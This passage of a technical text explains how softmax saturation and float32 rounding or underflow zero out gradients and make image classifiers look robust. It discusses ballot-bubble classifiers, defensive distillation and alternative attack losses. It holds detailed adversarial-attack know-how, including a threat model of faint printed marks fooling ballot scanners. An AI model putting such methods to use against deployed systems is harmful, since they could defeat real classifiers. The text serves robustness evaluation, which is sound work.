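The entries for the wrong classes are simply their probabilities, with nothing subtracted, so float32 can store them accurately even when they are very small, and they stay nonzero at much larger logit gaps. If a class trails the top class by $g$ logits, its probability is close to $e^{-g}$. The smallest number float32 stores at full precision is $2^{-126}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, which corresponds to a gap of $126 \log 2 \approx 87.3$. Subnormal numbers have fewer significant digits but extend the range down to $2^{-149}$, at a gap of 103.3, and rounding to the nearest number raises the limit to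 104.0. The underflow threshold is therefore about 104, but it drops to 87.3 with flush-to-zero, a setting in which some processors and libraries replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time.

Underflow affects each wrong class separately, and the whole gradient is zero only if even the runner-up has underflowed. The relevant quantity for underflow is therefore $\Delta$, whereas the rounding threshold depends on $m$.

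Multiplying the logits $(4, 1, 0)$ by 1, 10 and 100 illustrates all three conditions. The first class is correct, and the scaling doesn't change the predicted class.

| Logits | Exact gradient | Gradient in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 |
| 40, 10, 0 | −9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0, 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 400, 100, 0 | −5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹, 5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹, 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0, 0, 0 |

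In float64 the second row would keep all three entries. The third row would lose only the entry for the correct class, so float64 at a scale of 100 behaves like float32 at a scale of 10. If the code doesn't subtract the largest logit first, the exponential of 400 overflows float32, whose limit is about $e^{88.7}$, and the division then returns "not a number" instead of zero.

These thresholds apply to the gradient with respect to the logits. To reach the input, the backward pass multiplies that gradient by the weights of every layer, and the products can underflow even if the logit gradient did not. Averaging the loss over a batch of 128 images also divides every gradient by 128, so underflow starts at a logit gap about 4.9 smaller. Summing the loss instead avoids this division.

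### A gradient that points the wrong way

Losing the correct class's entry changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. The exact input gradient is $\sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$, but beyond the rounding threshold the computer returns $\sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$. The attack then raises the wrong classes' logits without accounting for the effect on the correct class's logit.

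Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the runner-up's logit at a rate of 1 and the correct class's logit at a rate of 2. Brightening it widens the margin between them, so the exact gradient has a negative entry for that pixel and PGD darkens it. If the correct class's term is missing, the entry is positive and PGD brightens the pixel by a full step. Such conflicts arise wherever two classes' logits respond to the same feature, as the logits for cat and dog might both respond to fur.

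With two classes, the error is usually milder. The cross-entropy gradients for the two logits are equal and opposite, so training pushes their last-layer weights in opposite directions, and the logits tend to become near negatives of each other. If $\nabla_x z_2$ is close to $-\nabla_x z_1$, dropping one term halves the gradient but leaves its direction almost unchanged.

The loss value also becomes 0 at the rounding threshold, since $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is computed as $\log 1 = 0$. Plain PGD never uses that value, but Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, uses it to choose the step size. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, Auto-PGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. If the computed loss is 0 at every point it visits, no step raises the loss, so Auto-PGD returns to its starting point at the first checkpoint, after 22% of the iterations.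 This happens even if the gradient was usable and the input was getting closer to the boundary.

### How lower precision moves the thresholds

The rounding thresholds below come from the previous section. The underflow threshold, the gap at which a wrong class's probability becomes zero, depends mainly on a format's exponent range. The last two columns give this threshold with and without flush-to-zero. The last column ignores the extra 0.7 that rounding to nearest can add.

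| Format | Confidence rounds to 1 above $m$ of | Zero with flush-to-zero above a gap of | Zero without it above a gap of |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| float32 | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
| float64 | 36.7 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

Bfloat16 has the same exponent range as float32 but only a third as many significant bits. As the margin grows, the correct class's gradient entry therefore becomes zero early while the other entries stay nonzero, which leaves a wide range of margins over which the gradient is nonzero but biased. In float16 this range is narrow, and the gradient can go from accurate to zero as the margin grows by a few logits. So moving an evaluation from float32 to float16 for speed may make a classifier look more robust, although its decision boundary has barely moved.

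### The ballot classifiers

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found missing gradients in ordinary, undefended classifiers. They studied the machines that count paper ballots in the United States, which must detect whether a voter has filled in each bubble. In their threat model, a ballot printer adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the machine reads it as marked. The classifiers they tested were common designs, none of which is known to run in a real counting machine.

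The first dataset, Gray-B, contains 42,679 greyscale images of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels. The second, Gray-C, adds 423,703 artificial marks close to the point where an optical scanner changes its reading. The models trained on each dataset were a linear support vector machine (SVM), three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins). Nearly all of them exceeded 99.9% accuracy on the plain bubbles, because blank and filled bubbles are so easy to tell apart. SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 were trained with Adam and no weight decay, which lets margins keep growing after the training set is classified correctly.

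To look for missing gradients, the researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles that each model classified correctly. At each step they checked whether the largest entry of the input gradient was exactly zero. For ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, it was zero at the first step for all 500 marked and all 500 unmarked bubbles. For SimpleCNN trained on the same data, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles but none of the unmarked ones. The SVM had no zero gradients.

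In a separate experiment, they attacked all six models with Auto-PGD, once with cross-entropy and once with a margin loss, which for two classes is the difference between the logits. The budgets ranged from 4/255 to 255/255. The largest lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so no model should keep any robust accuracy at that budget.

| Model and training data | Zero gradient at first step, of 1,000 bubbles | Robust accuracy at 255/255, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy at 255/255, margin loss |
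|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gray-B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SVM, Gray-C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | 500 | .500 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | 498 | .500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | 179 | .644 | 0 |

In the first five rows, the share of bubbles that survive the cross-entropy attack almost equals the share that started with a zero gradient. We would expect this if the attack left the zero-gradient bubbles unchanged and succeeded on all the others.

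ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C is the exception, and the model for which the choice of loss matters most at a realistic budget. At 4/255, a change too faint to notice, its robust accuracy was .168 under cross-entropy and 0 under the margin loss. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD rose to .304 at 8/255 and .647 at 16/255. Plain PGD gave .166 at every budget, close to the 17.9% of bubbles with a zero gradient at the first step, though the two experiments may have drawn different bubbles. Auto-PGD probably did worse than plain PGD because its first step is twice the budget. A step that large can land in another saturated region, where the computed loss is 0 and so shows no increase.

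A zero gradient makes the cross-entropy result uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model is easy to fool. ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B had no usable gradient on any bubble, but its robust accuracy against the margin-loss attack was 1.000 at 4/255 and 8/255, and .921 at 32/255. The cross-entropy attack's figure of 1.000 was correct at the two smaller budgets, but the attack would have produced that figure even if the model were easy to fool.

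Some of the study's other numbers are harder to interpret. For a few models, the average confidences listed for the two classes do not add up to 1, so they cannot be plain averages of softmax outputs. The single-step fast gradient sign method, also with cross-entropy, reduced the accuracy of ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B to 0 at the full budget. With a zero gradient, that method would have left every image unchanged, so the run must have differed from the PGD test in some way. Mahmood and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. The zero counts and the comparison between losses do not depend on these figures.

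The researchers also printed the margin-loss images on paper, scanned them and passed them through a noise-removing network. At a budget of 16/255, 3.8% of the blank bubbles then fooled ResNet-20, 86.4% fooled CaiT and all of them fooled the SVM, but none fooled SimpleCNN or VGG-16. Even small success rates matter here, because the researchers estimate that a 10% rate could shift the result of a two-candidate race by 2.5 percentage points if 12% of voters leave that race blank. A tester who relied on cross-entropy alone could have approved a classifier vulnerable to such an attack.

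### Does the reported zero depend on flush-to-zero?

To explain the zeros, Mahmood and colleagues compared two similar-looking marks that ResNet-20 classified correctly. Input A, with logits of about $(49.2, -48.6)$, produced a zero gradient, while input B, with logits of about $(18.5, -18.1)$, did not. They attribute A's zero to underflow when the computer divides $e^{-48.6}$ by $e^{49.2}$.

The gap for A is 97.8 logits, which lies between the two underflow thresholds for float32. The wrong class's probability is $e^{-97.8}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$. This is too small for a normal float32 number but is still about 240 times the smallest subnormal one. Standard arithmetic would store it, so the division gives exactly zero only if the hardware or software flushes subnormal numbers.

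Without flush-to-zero, the gradient could still vanish later in the backward pass. The next operation multiplies it by the last layer's weights, and any weight smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude would bring the product below the smallest positive number that float32 can store. Earlier layers could then reduce any remaining gradient to zero. But the researchers report seeing the zero at the softmax layer itself, which suggests that flush-to-zero caused it. Repeating the test on other hardware may therefore give a different number of zero gradients for margins between 87 and 104, even with identical weights.

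Input B has a gap of 36.6, and its wrong class has a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$. The gradient is nonzero, but the confidence rounds to 1 in float32, so the correct class's term in the gradient becomes zero. This probably does little harm because B's two logits are nearly negatives of each other. On a classifier with many classes, an input with the same gap could pass a test for zero gradients and still send the attack in a poor direction.

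The study also names TensorFloat-32 as a partial cause. In this reduced-precision mode, Nvidia processors round the numbers that go into a convolution to 11 significant bits. This rounding can change the logits slightly, but it doesn't change the softmax's thresholds, because the softmax is not a convolution. Even a 1% error in A's logits would change the gap by only about one. The researchers did not test 64-bit arithmetic, which would store A's wrong-class probability easily.

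### Dividing the logits to bring the gradient back

If large logits are removing the gradient, dividing them by a constant should restore it without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 as a defence. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, first on the original network and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On 1,000 test images, they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

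Without dividing the logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing them was enough to give a much lower estimate of robustness. This estimate is more accurate because the division doesn't change which inputs are adversarial.

They also tested the same network on the full test set, where it classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Under cross-entropy, its robust accuracy was 78.94% for PGD at three step sizes, with and without momentum, and for Auto-PGD. It was about 40% with a margin loss and 47.99% under a search that used no gradients, so the cross-entropy attacks had overestimated robust accuracy by about 39 percentage points.

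The seven identical results are themselves a warning sign. Step size normally makes some difference, and on most other networks in the comparison the same seven attacks differed by at least a few tenths of a point. When changing the attack doesn't change the result, the most likely reason is that the attack isn't changing most of the inputs.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, owed its apparent success to large logits. It trains two networks of the same design in sequence. The first trains with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, often 100. This network then labels every training image with its full vector of probabilities, and the second network trains on those labels at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 for deployment.

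The change of temperature had a more important effect than the smoothing the defenders expected from the softer labels. During training, the second network has to produce suitable probabilities after its logits are divided by $T$, so it learns logits about $T$ times as large as usual. At temperature 1 the logits are no longer scaled down, and the softmax saturates. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

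The defence appeared very effective against the attacks of the time. The original evaluation used an attack that picks a few pixels at a time by their gradients and sets them fully on or fully off. At $T = 100$, its success rate on MNIST fell to 0.45%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) then reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by dividing the logits by $T$ again before the softmax, which restored the gradients to a usable size. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The revised attack reached its chosen target class on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% of images and needed to change more pixels, so distillation gave no measurable protection against this attack. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary network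 because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

Using logits instead of probabilities avoids the softmax's rounding, but it would not have been enough to repair the original attack. The attack selects pixels by comparing how much they raise the target's logit with how much they lower all the other logits combined. A class whose logit rises from −100 to −90 still has practically no probability, but the rule gives that change as much weight as an equal change that affects the prediction. Distillation enlarges all logit changes, including these irrelevant ones, so the attack rejects useful pixels. An attack on logits therefore still has to concentrate on the classes the model could plausibly predict.

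The same two researchers later used the margin loss described in the first section to attack networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. The average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail more often without moving the decision boundary further from the inputs.

### Networks trained to saturate

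Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) produced saturation on purpose in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They observed that parts of a biological neuron behave like switches, staying far below or far above a threshold so that small disturbances have little effect. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every unit toward the flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid unit, the flat parts are where the output is close to 0 or 1. Their paper therefore uses "saturated" to describe units in every layer, as well as the final confidence.

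On MNIST, under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25, the saturated network kept 98.45% accuracy, compared with 83.83% for an adversarially trained network and 5.62% for an ordinary convolutional network. The saturated network lost almost no accuracy on clean images.

Because a single step is a weak test, Nayebi and Ganguli also tried targeted iterative attacks on a fully connected saturated network. Adam usually fooled an ordinary network in under 10 iterations. On the saturated network it failed in several cases, including a 30-million-iteration attempt to turn a 3 into a 7. L-BFGS, a second-order optimiser, always fooled the ordinary network, usually in one or two iterations. On the saturated network it failed within 1,000 iterations for most pairs of classes, even when it started from the image the network was least certain about.

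The researchers also measured how fast the output probabilities changed along straight lines between images of different classes. For saturated networks, the output was flat almost everywhere, with sharp jumps where the predicted class changed. They saw this flatness as a source of robustness, since an input can move far without much effect on the output. But flatness does not determine how far away the jump is, and a gradient measured on the flat part contains almost no information about whether the jump lies far from the input or well within the budget.

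Softmax saturation weakens a targeted attack only after the attack has succeeded, so it cannot explain why these targeted attacks failed. The problem must lie deeper in the network. Software commonly computes the slope of a sigmoid as $\sigma(h)(1 - \sigma(h))$, where $h$ is the unit's input and $\sigma(h)$ its output. In float32, $\sigma(h)$ rounds to 1 when $h$ exceeds 16.6, by the same arithmetic as for the softmax, and the computed slope is then exactly zero. If enough units saturate this way, no gradient reaches the image, whatever loss the attack uses.

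Brendel and Bethge replied in a short comment the same year. They found that the attacks had failed, even with thirty million iterations, because of numerical limits in computing the gradients, and that a simple way of stabilising the computation made attacks succeed efficiently. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness of highly saturated networks to be more than a numerical effect.

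### Counting zero gradients at each step

The most direct test is to record, for every input and attack step, the gradient's largest absolute entry, the share of its entries that are exactly zero, the stored confidence and whether the label has changed.

If the largest absolute entry of the gradient is zero at the first step of a deterministic attack, the input will never move, and its survival is not evidence of robustness. With a random start or momentum, the attack may lose only some of its steps. But in the ballot test, 20 steps of 0.00155 add up to exactly the budget of 0.031, so an attack that started at the original image and lost even one step could not reach the edge of the allowed region. In a targeted attack, zeros are harmless if they appear after the model already predicts the target class.

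Rounding can distort the gradient without making it zero. If the stored confidence is 1, the gradient lacks the correct class's term, as it did for ballot input B. Recomputing the gradient in float64 on a few such inputs will show what share of its entries change sign. Since PGD uses only the signs, that share measures how badly rounding has misdirected the attack.

Zeros also have causes other than saturation. A pixel at the border of the image may not affect the network, and preprocessing may round pixel values, as in Goodfellow's staircase example. To separate these causes, the tester can compute the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits for the same input. If this gradient is nonzero while the cross-entropy gradient is zero, the softmax is causing the zeros, and changing the loss or scaling down the logits should help. If both gradients are zero, the gradient is disappearing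 inside the network or before it, as in Nayebi and Ganguli's networks, and changing the loss won't restore it.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) report a negative check for saturation in *Strength in Numbers*. They had adversarially trained four CIFAR-10 networks as an ensemble that averages the networks' probabilities. Each network applies its own softmax before the averaging, so they worried that saturation might be hiding gradients. They attacked the networks through their logits instead, doubling the number of iterations until accuracy stopped falling, and got a robust accuracy of 49.7%. They then removed the softmax from the ensemble, averaging logits instead of probabilities, and got 48.7%. Accuracy on clean images also dropped, from 87.6% to 86.4%, so the small difference in robust accuracy is no sign of hidden gradients. After such a result, a tester can reasonably look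 elsewhere for weaknesses in the attack.

### Robust accuracy that rises with the budget

Every change allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot increase with $\varepsilon$. If measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed adversarial examples already found at a smaller one. Under cross-entropy, the measured accuracy of VGG-16 trained on Gray-C fell to 0 at 64/255 and then rose to .453 at 255/255. Random starting points can change the result for one or two inputs, but they cannot explain a rise that large.

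A tester can remove the rise in accuracy from a report by counting an input as fooled at every budget above the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded. This is valid because the larger budgets still allow the smaller change. But it does not repair the attack, so the remaining accuracy figures may still be too high.

A curve that doesn't rise is only weak evidence that the attack works. Plain PGD gave ResNet-20 a constant .166, which is suspicious because a sixty-fold larger budget should have let the attack fool more inputs.

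### Survival under an unlimited budget

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the full budget of the ballot study is $\varepsilon = 1$. True robust accuracy is then 0 for any classifier that predicts more than one class, so the attack has failed on every input that is still classified correctly. The test takes little compute, requires no access to the network's internals and gives a clear result, such as the measured robust accuracy of 1.000 for ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B.

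Comparing the inputs that survive the attack with those that had zero gradients helps show why the attack failed. If they are the same inputs, as the matching counts suggest for the ballot networks, the zero gradients explain the failure. If the survivors had usable gradients, the attack may have too few steps, too small a step size, or another fault covered in a later section.

An attack that brings robust accuracy to 0 at the full budget can still overestimate it at a small one. Twins trained on Gray-C reaches 0 at the full budget, and its robust accuracy never rises with the budget. Yet at 4/255 its robust accuracy was .243 under cross-entropy and .011 under the margin loss. An attack may succeed only with a large budget because it needs one to escape a saturated starting point or to make up for poor directions.

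### A gradient-free attack that does better

A gradient attack uses more information than a random search, so it should normally find more adversarial examples. Croce and Hein compared their gradient attack, Auto-PGD, with Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if the loss improves. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was stronger, as expected, leaving a robust accuracy of 44.75% compared with 53.10% for Square Attack. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, Square Attack was stronger, leaving 47.99% compared with 79.67% for a single Auto-PGD run.

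The reversal shows that the gradients are masked (see the first section), but it doesn't show that saturation is the cause. Another network in the comparison had outputs that jump discontinuously as the image changes. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%, while Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced it only to 39.99%. Changing the loss helped much less than it did for Atzmon and colleagues' network, because the gradients themselves were misleading. When the attack is stuck because its gradient is exactly zero, the gradient of the logit difference can distinguish saturation from misleading gradients. Dividing the logits is a second check.

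Comparing Auto-PGD on cross-entropy with Square Attack can miss a weakness in the gradient attack. On a network by Kim and Wang, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 56.64% and Square Attack only to 61.30%, as expected when the gradient is useful, but the best combination of attacks lowered it to 34.22%.

The gradient-free attack also needs access to the logits, or at least to probabilities that have not been rounded. If it receives only probabilities stored as 1 and 0, nearly every change it tries produces the same loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. The attack then fails on the same inputs as the cross-entropy attack, and their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that the classifier is robust.

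## Choosing a loss that works on a saturated classifier

If the softmax is removing the gradient, the attacker can keep the same attack and change the loss. The alternative losses either omit the softmax or control the size of the logits that enter it. All of them work on inputs where cross-entropy fails, but none is the strongest on every classifier, and some models resist attacks that use one loss but have almost no defence against attacks that use another.

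### Cross-entropy before and after the attack succeeds

As the first section showed, saturation weakens an untargeted cross-entropy attack before it succeeds, but weakens a targeted one only afterwards. The loss gradient with respect to the logits is the difference between the predicted probabilities and a one-hot label, which shrinks to zero as the classifier becomes certain of that label.

Suppose the logits are $(40, 10, 0)$ and the first class is correct. The largest entry of the untargeted direction is about $10^{-13}$, but the direction for a targeted attack toward the second class is almost exactly $(-1, 1, 0)$. If the attack succeeds and the logits become $(10, 40, 0)$, the targeted direction becomes tiny and the untargeted one becomes about $(-1, 1, 0)$.

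Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, call $(-1, 1, 0)$ a "label flip" vector because it lowers the predicted class's logit and raises the target's by the same amount. This vector is also the gradient of the target logit minus the predicted logit, so in the phases where saturation is harmless, saturation turns cross-entropy into a margin loss.

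This suggests that an attacker who has only cross-entropy available can work around saturation by running one targeted attack for each wrong class. The first step of each attack has a full-sized gradient even if the logit gap is far beyond the underflow threshold. The ballot classifiers have only two classes, so a single run should have worked on them. A classifier with a thousand classes would require 999 runs, unless the attacker tries only the most likely targets.

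Yu and colleagues analyse rounding error in all four phases. They multiply the logits by $c = a/\Delta$ before the softmax, which changes the logit margin from $\Delta$ to $a$, and look for the value of $a$ that minimises the relative error. To find it, they write the gradient as a sum of differences between logits adjacent in rank and identify the coefficient that limits the accuracy of the relevant terms. In the table, $p_1$ is the scaled probability of the top class and $p_t$ is that of the target.

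| Attack | Phase | Coefficient | Effect of a very large $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Before success | $c(1-p_1)$ | Falls to zero |
| Untargeted | After success | $c\,p_1$ | Keeps growing |
| Targeted | Before success | $c(p_1-p_t)$ | Keeps growing |
| Targeted | After success | $c(1-p_1)$ | Falls to zero |

Their bound on the relative error divides a fixed rounding error, $2^{-23}$ for float32, by the size of the term. A fixed error suits the correct class's entry, which comes from subtracting 1 from a number close to 1. It is too pessimistic for the wrong classes' probabilities, because float32 rounding errors shrink with the size of the number stored. The analysis is therefore more reliable for identifying dangerous phases than for estimating the size of the error.

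In the two growing phases, Yu and colleagues stop increasing $a$ when the probability of the class named in the loss would underflow. This limit isn't strictly necessary for the gradient, since that class's gradient entry has a magnitude of 1 whether its probability is $10^{-40}$ or zero.

### The margin loss

The untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss is

$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

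The margin loss $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$ equals $-\Delta$ while the correct class leads. Its input gradient is $\nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$, where $i$ is the strongest wrong class. This gradient is not multiplied by a probability, so high confidence cannot shrink it.

Croce and Hein point out another advantage of the loss: it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, whereas cross-entropy has no such threshold. For example, if the first class is correct, cross-entropy is higher at a point with probabilities $(0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$ than at one with $(0.45, 0.55, 0)$ (0.92 against 0.80), although only the second point is adversarial. An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore choose a correctly classified point over an adversarial one, a problem unrelated to saturation.

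The margin loss uses only two logits at a time, so if two wrong classes are nearly tied, the runner-up can change from step to step and the attack may keep switching direction. The loss also scales with the logits. This doesn't affect sign steps, but it does affect attacks that balance the loss against a distance term. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

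Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) to be independent of scale. With $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq z_{(3)}$ for the sorted logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every logit by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss lies between $-1$ and 0 on a correctly classified input and is positive only if the classifier is wrong.

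The denominator requires at least three classes. With two, the only available replacement is $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$, which equals the numerator on every correctly classified input, so the loss would be constant at $-1$ there and its gradient would be zero. The usual fix is to drop the denominator, which leaves the margin loss.

The targeted version has a similar problem when the target is the third-ranked class. Croce and Hein avoid it with a different denominator:

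$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}.$$

This version needs at least four classes.

The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. Let $r$ be the ratio $(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})/(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})$. Differentiating the loss on a correctly classified input gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{-(1-r)\nabla_x z_{(1)} + \nabla_x z_{(2)} - r\,\nabla_x z_{(3)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

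For logits of $(40, 10, 8)$, $r$ is 0.94. The correct class then has a weight of $-0.06$, while the third class has $-0.94$. The attack mostly widens the gap between the two wrong logits and does little to lower the correct one. As the runner-up moves ahead of the third class, $r$ falls and the direction improves, but the attack has used up steps by then. Highly confident inputs are prone to this because a large lead makes the difference between the other two logits relatively small.

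### Cross-entropy on rescaled logits

A third approach keeps cross-entropy and divides the logits by the current margin:

$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta_{\text{value}}},\ y\right).$$

Yu and Xu introduced the loss in 2023, and its name stands for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". The subscript means that the software treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, a two-class loss would have zero gradient, because a margin divided by itself is always 1.

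After the division, the top two logits differ by exactly 1. With two classes, the correct class then has a probability of 0.73, however certain the original classifier was, so the softmax cannot round or underflow. MIFPE also retains every class. On the logits $(40, 10, 8)$, it gives the two wrong classes almost equal weight and directly pushes down the correct class's logit.

T-MIFPE, from Yu and colleagues, replaces the margin of 1 with the best value from the four-phase analysis, $a^*$, and recomputes it at every step. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, this value satisfies

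$$a^* = \frac{\Delta B(B-1)}{-S}, \quad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}.$$

Both $B$ and $S$ depend on $a^*$ through $c$, so the attacker has to solve the equation numerically.

With two classes, the condition for the best margin $a^*$ reduces to $(a-1)e^a = 1$, which gives $a^* = 1.28$. The coefficient at $a = 1$ is already 97% of its maximum. With ten classes and the nine wrong ones tied, $a^*$ rises to 2.1, and a margin of 1 still gives 70% of the maximum. With plain cross-entropy at a margin of 20, the coefficient is millions of times smaller than its maximum, so almost all of the benefit comes from dividing the logits, not from choosing the exact margin.

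MIFPE's division by $\Delta$ fails if the top two logits are exactly equal, so the code should add a small constant to $\Delta$. The loss value also no longer measures progress. With two classes, it is 0.31 at every correctly classified point, however close the input is to the boundary. Auto-PGD sets its step size by comparing loss values, so with MIFPE it should compare margins instead. Yu and colleagues avoided the issue by fixing the step sizes in advance.

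### Scale-invariant PGD

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes SI-PGD, an attack that replaces the logits in the loss with scaled cosines. In most networks, the last layer gives class $k$ the logit $W_k^\top h + b_k$, where $h$ is the feature vector from the previous layer, $W_k$ is the class's weight vector and $b_k$ is its bias. SI-PGD instead applies cross-entropy to $s\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $W_k$ and $h$, and $s$ is a constant.

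Enlarging the weights doesn't change the angles, and a cosine always lies between $-1$ and 1. Xu and colleagues use this bound to prove that the confidence cannot approach 1, but their proof takes $s = 1$, which limits the margin to 2. In their experiments they set $s = 15$, which raises the limit to 30, and float32 rounds the confidence to 1 at a margin of about 17. The confidence can therefore still round to 1, particularly in a two-class network whose weight vectors point in opposite directions, although underflow remains impossible.

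The method needs access to the features and a linear last layer. It also ignores the biases and the lengths of the weight vectors, which both affect the classifier's prediction. The class with the smallest angle is not always the class with the largest logit, so the attack may work toward a boundary slightly different from the classifier's.

Xu and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and HYDRA trains networks with most of their weights removed. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

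| Defence and network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | SI-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 56.64 | 54.95 | 57.47 | 54.65 |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 57.16 | 55.45 | 57.15 | 55.27 |
| MART, ResNet-18 | 55.41 | 51.50 | 53.42 | 51.32 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.84 | 60.54 | 62.41 | 60.13 |

SI-PGD was the strongest attack in every row, but its lead over the margin loss was at most 0.4 points here and 1.2 points on the other models Xu and colleagues tested. Even that lead is uncertain, because they write the formulas for the margin loss and DLR with softmax outputs in place of logits. This may be a notation error, but if their code did the same, both losses were subject to the saturation problem they are meant to avoid.

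A more serious limitation appeared when the researchers used the same angles to train a defence, because the networks learned to resist the angle loss without becoming more robust. As the scale $s$ in training rose from 10 to 60, robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 58.5% under SI-PGD but fell from 50.1% to 49.1% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of several attacks.

### Higher precision and random starts

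An attacker can also keep ordinary cross-entropy and compute it in float64, where rounding and underflow become a problem only at much higher confidence. This is the least intrusive fix and is useful for checking a few inputs, but double precision is slow on most graphics processors, and the method still fails if the classifier is confident enough.

Converting only the logits to float64 takes less compute but is less effective. The software converts the gradient back to float32 before passing it through the network, so entries below about $10^{-45}$ become zero again. Multiplying the loss by a large constant first prevents this, and the constant doesn't affect sign steps. The attacker can also recover the correct class's missing entry without extra precision by setting it to minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities.

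Random starts help if the margin is below the threshold at some starting points within the budget. If the whole allowed region is saturated, they don't help. Xu and colleagues' results suggest the usual gain on adversarially trained models, which are unlikely to be numerically saturated. Five random restarts lowered the accuracy under cross-entropy by 0.3 to 0.5 points, using five times the compute. Switching to the margin loss in a single run lowered it by 1.3 to 3.9 points with no extra compute.

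### How the losses compare

Croce and Hein tested each loss on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Under Auto-PGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Atzmon and colleagues' saturated network accounts for nearly one point of the gap between cross-entropy and the other two losses. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, so Croce and Hein consider DLR more dependable. For models trained for $\ell_2$ robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

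Yu and colleagues tested 30 models with 100 steps of PGD, using momentum and a gradually shrinking step size. The last column of the table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 iterations. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Data and defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
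|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
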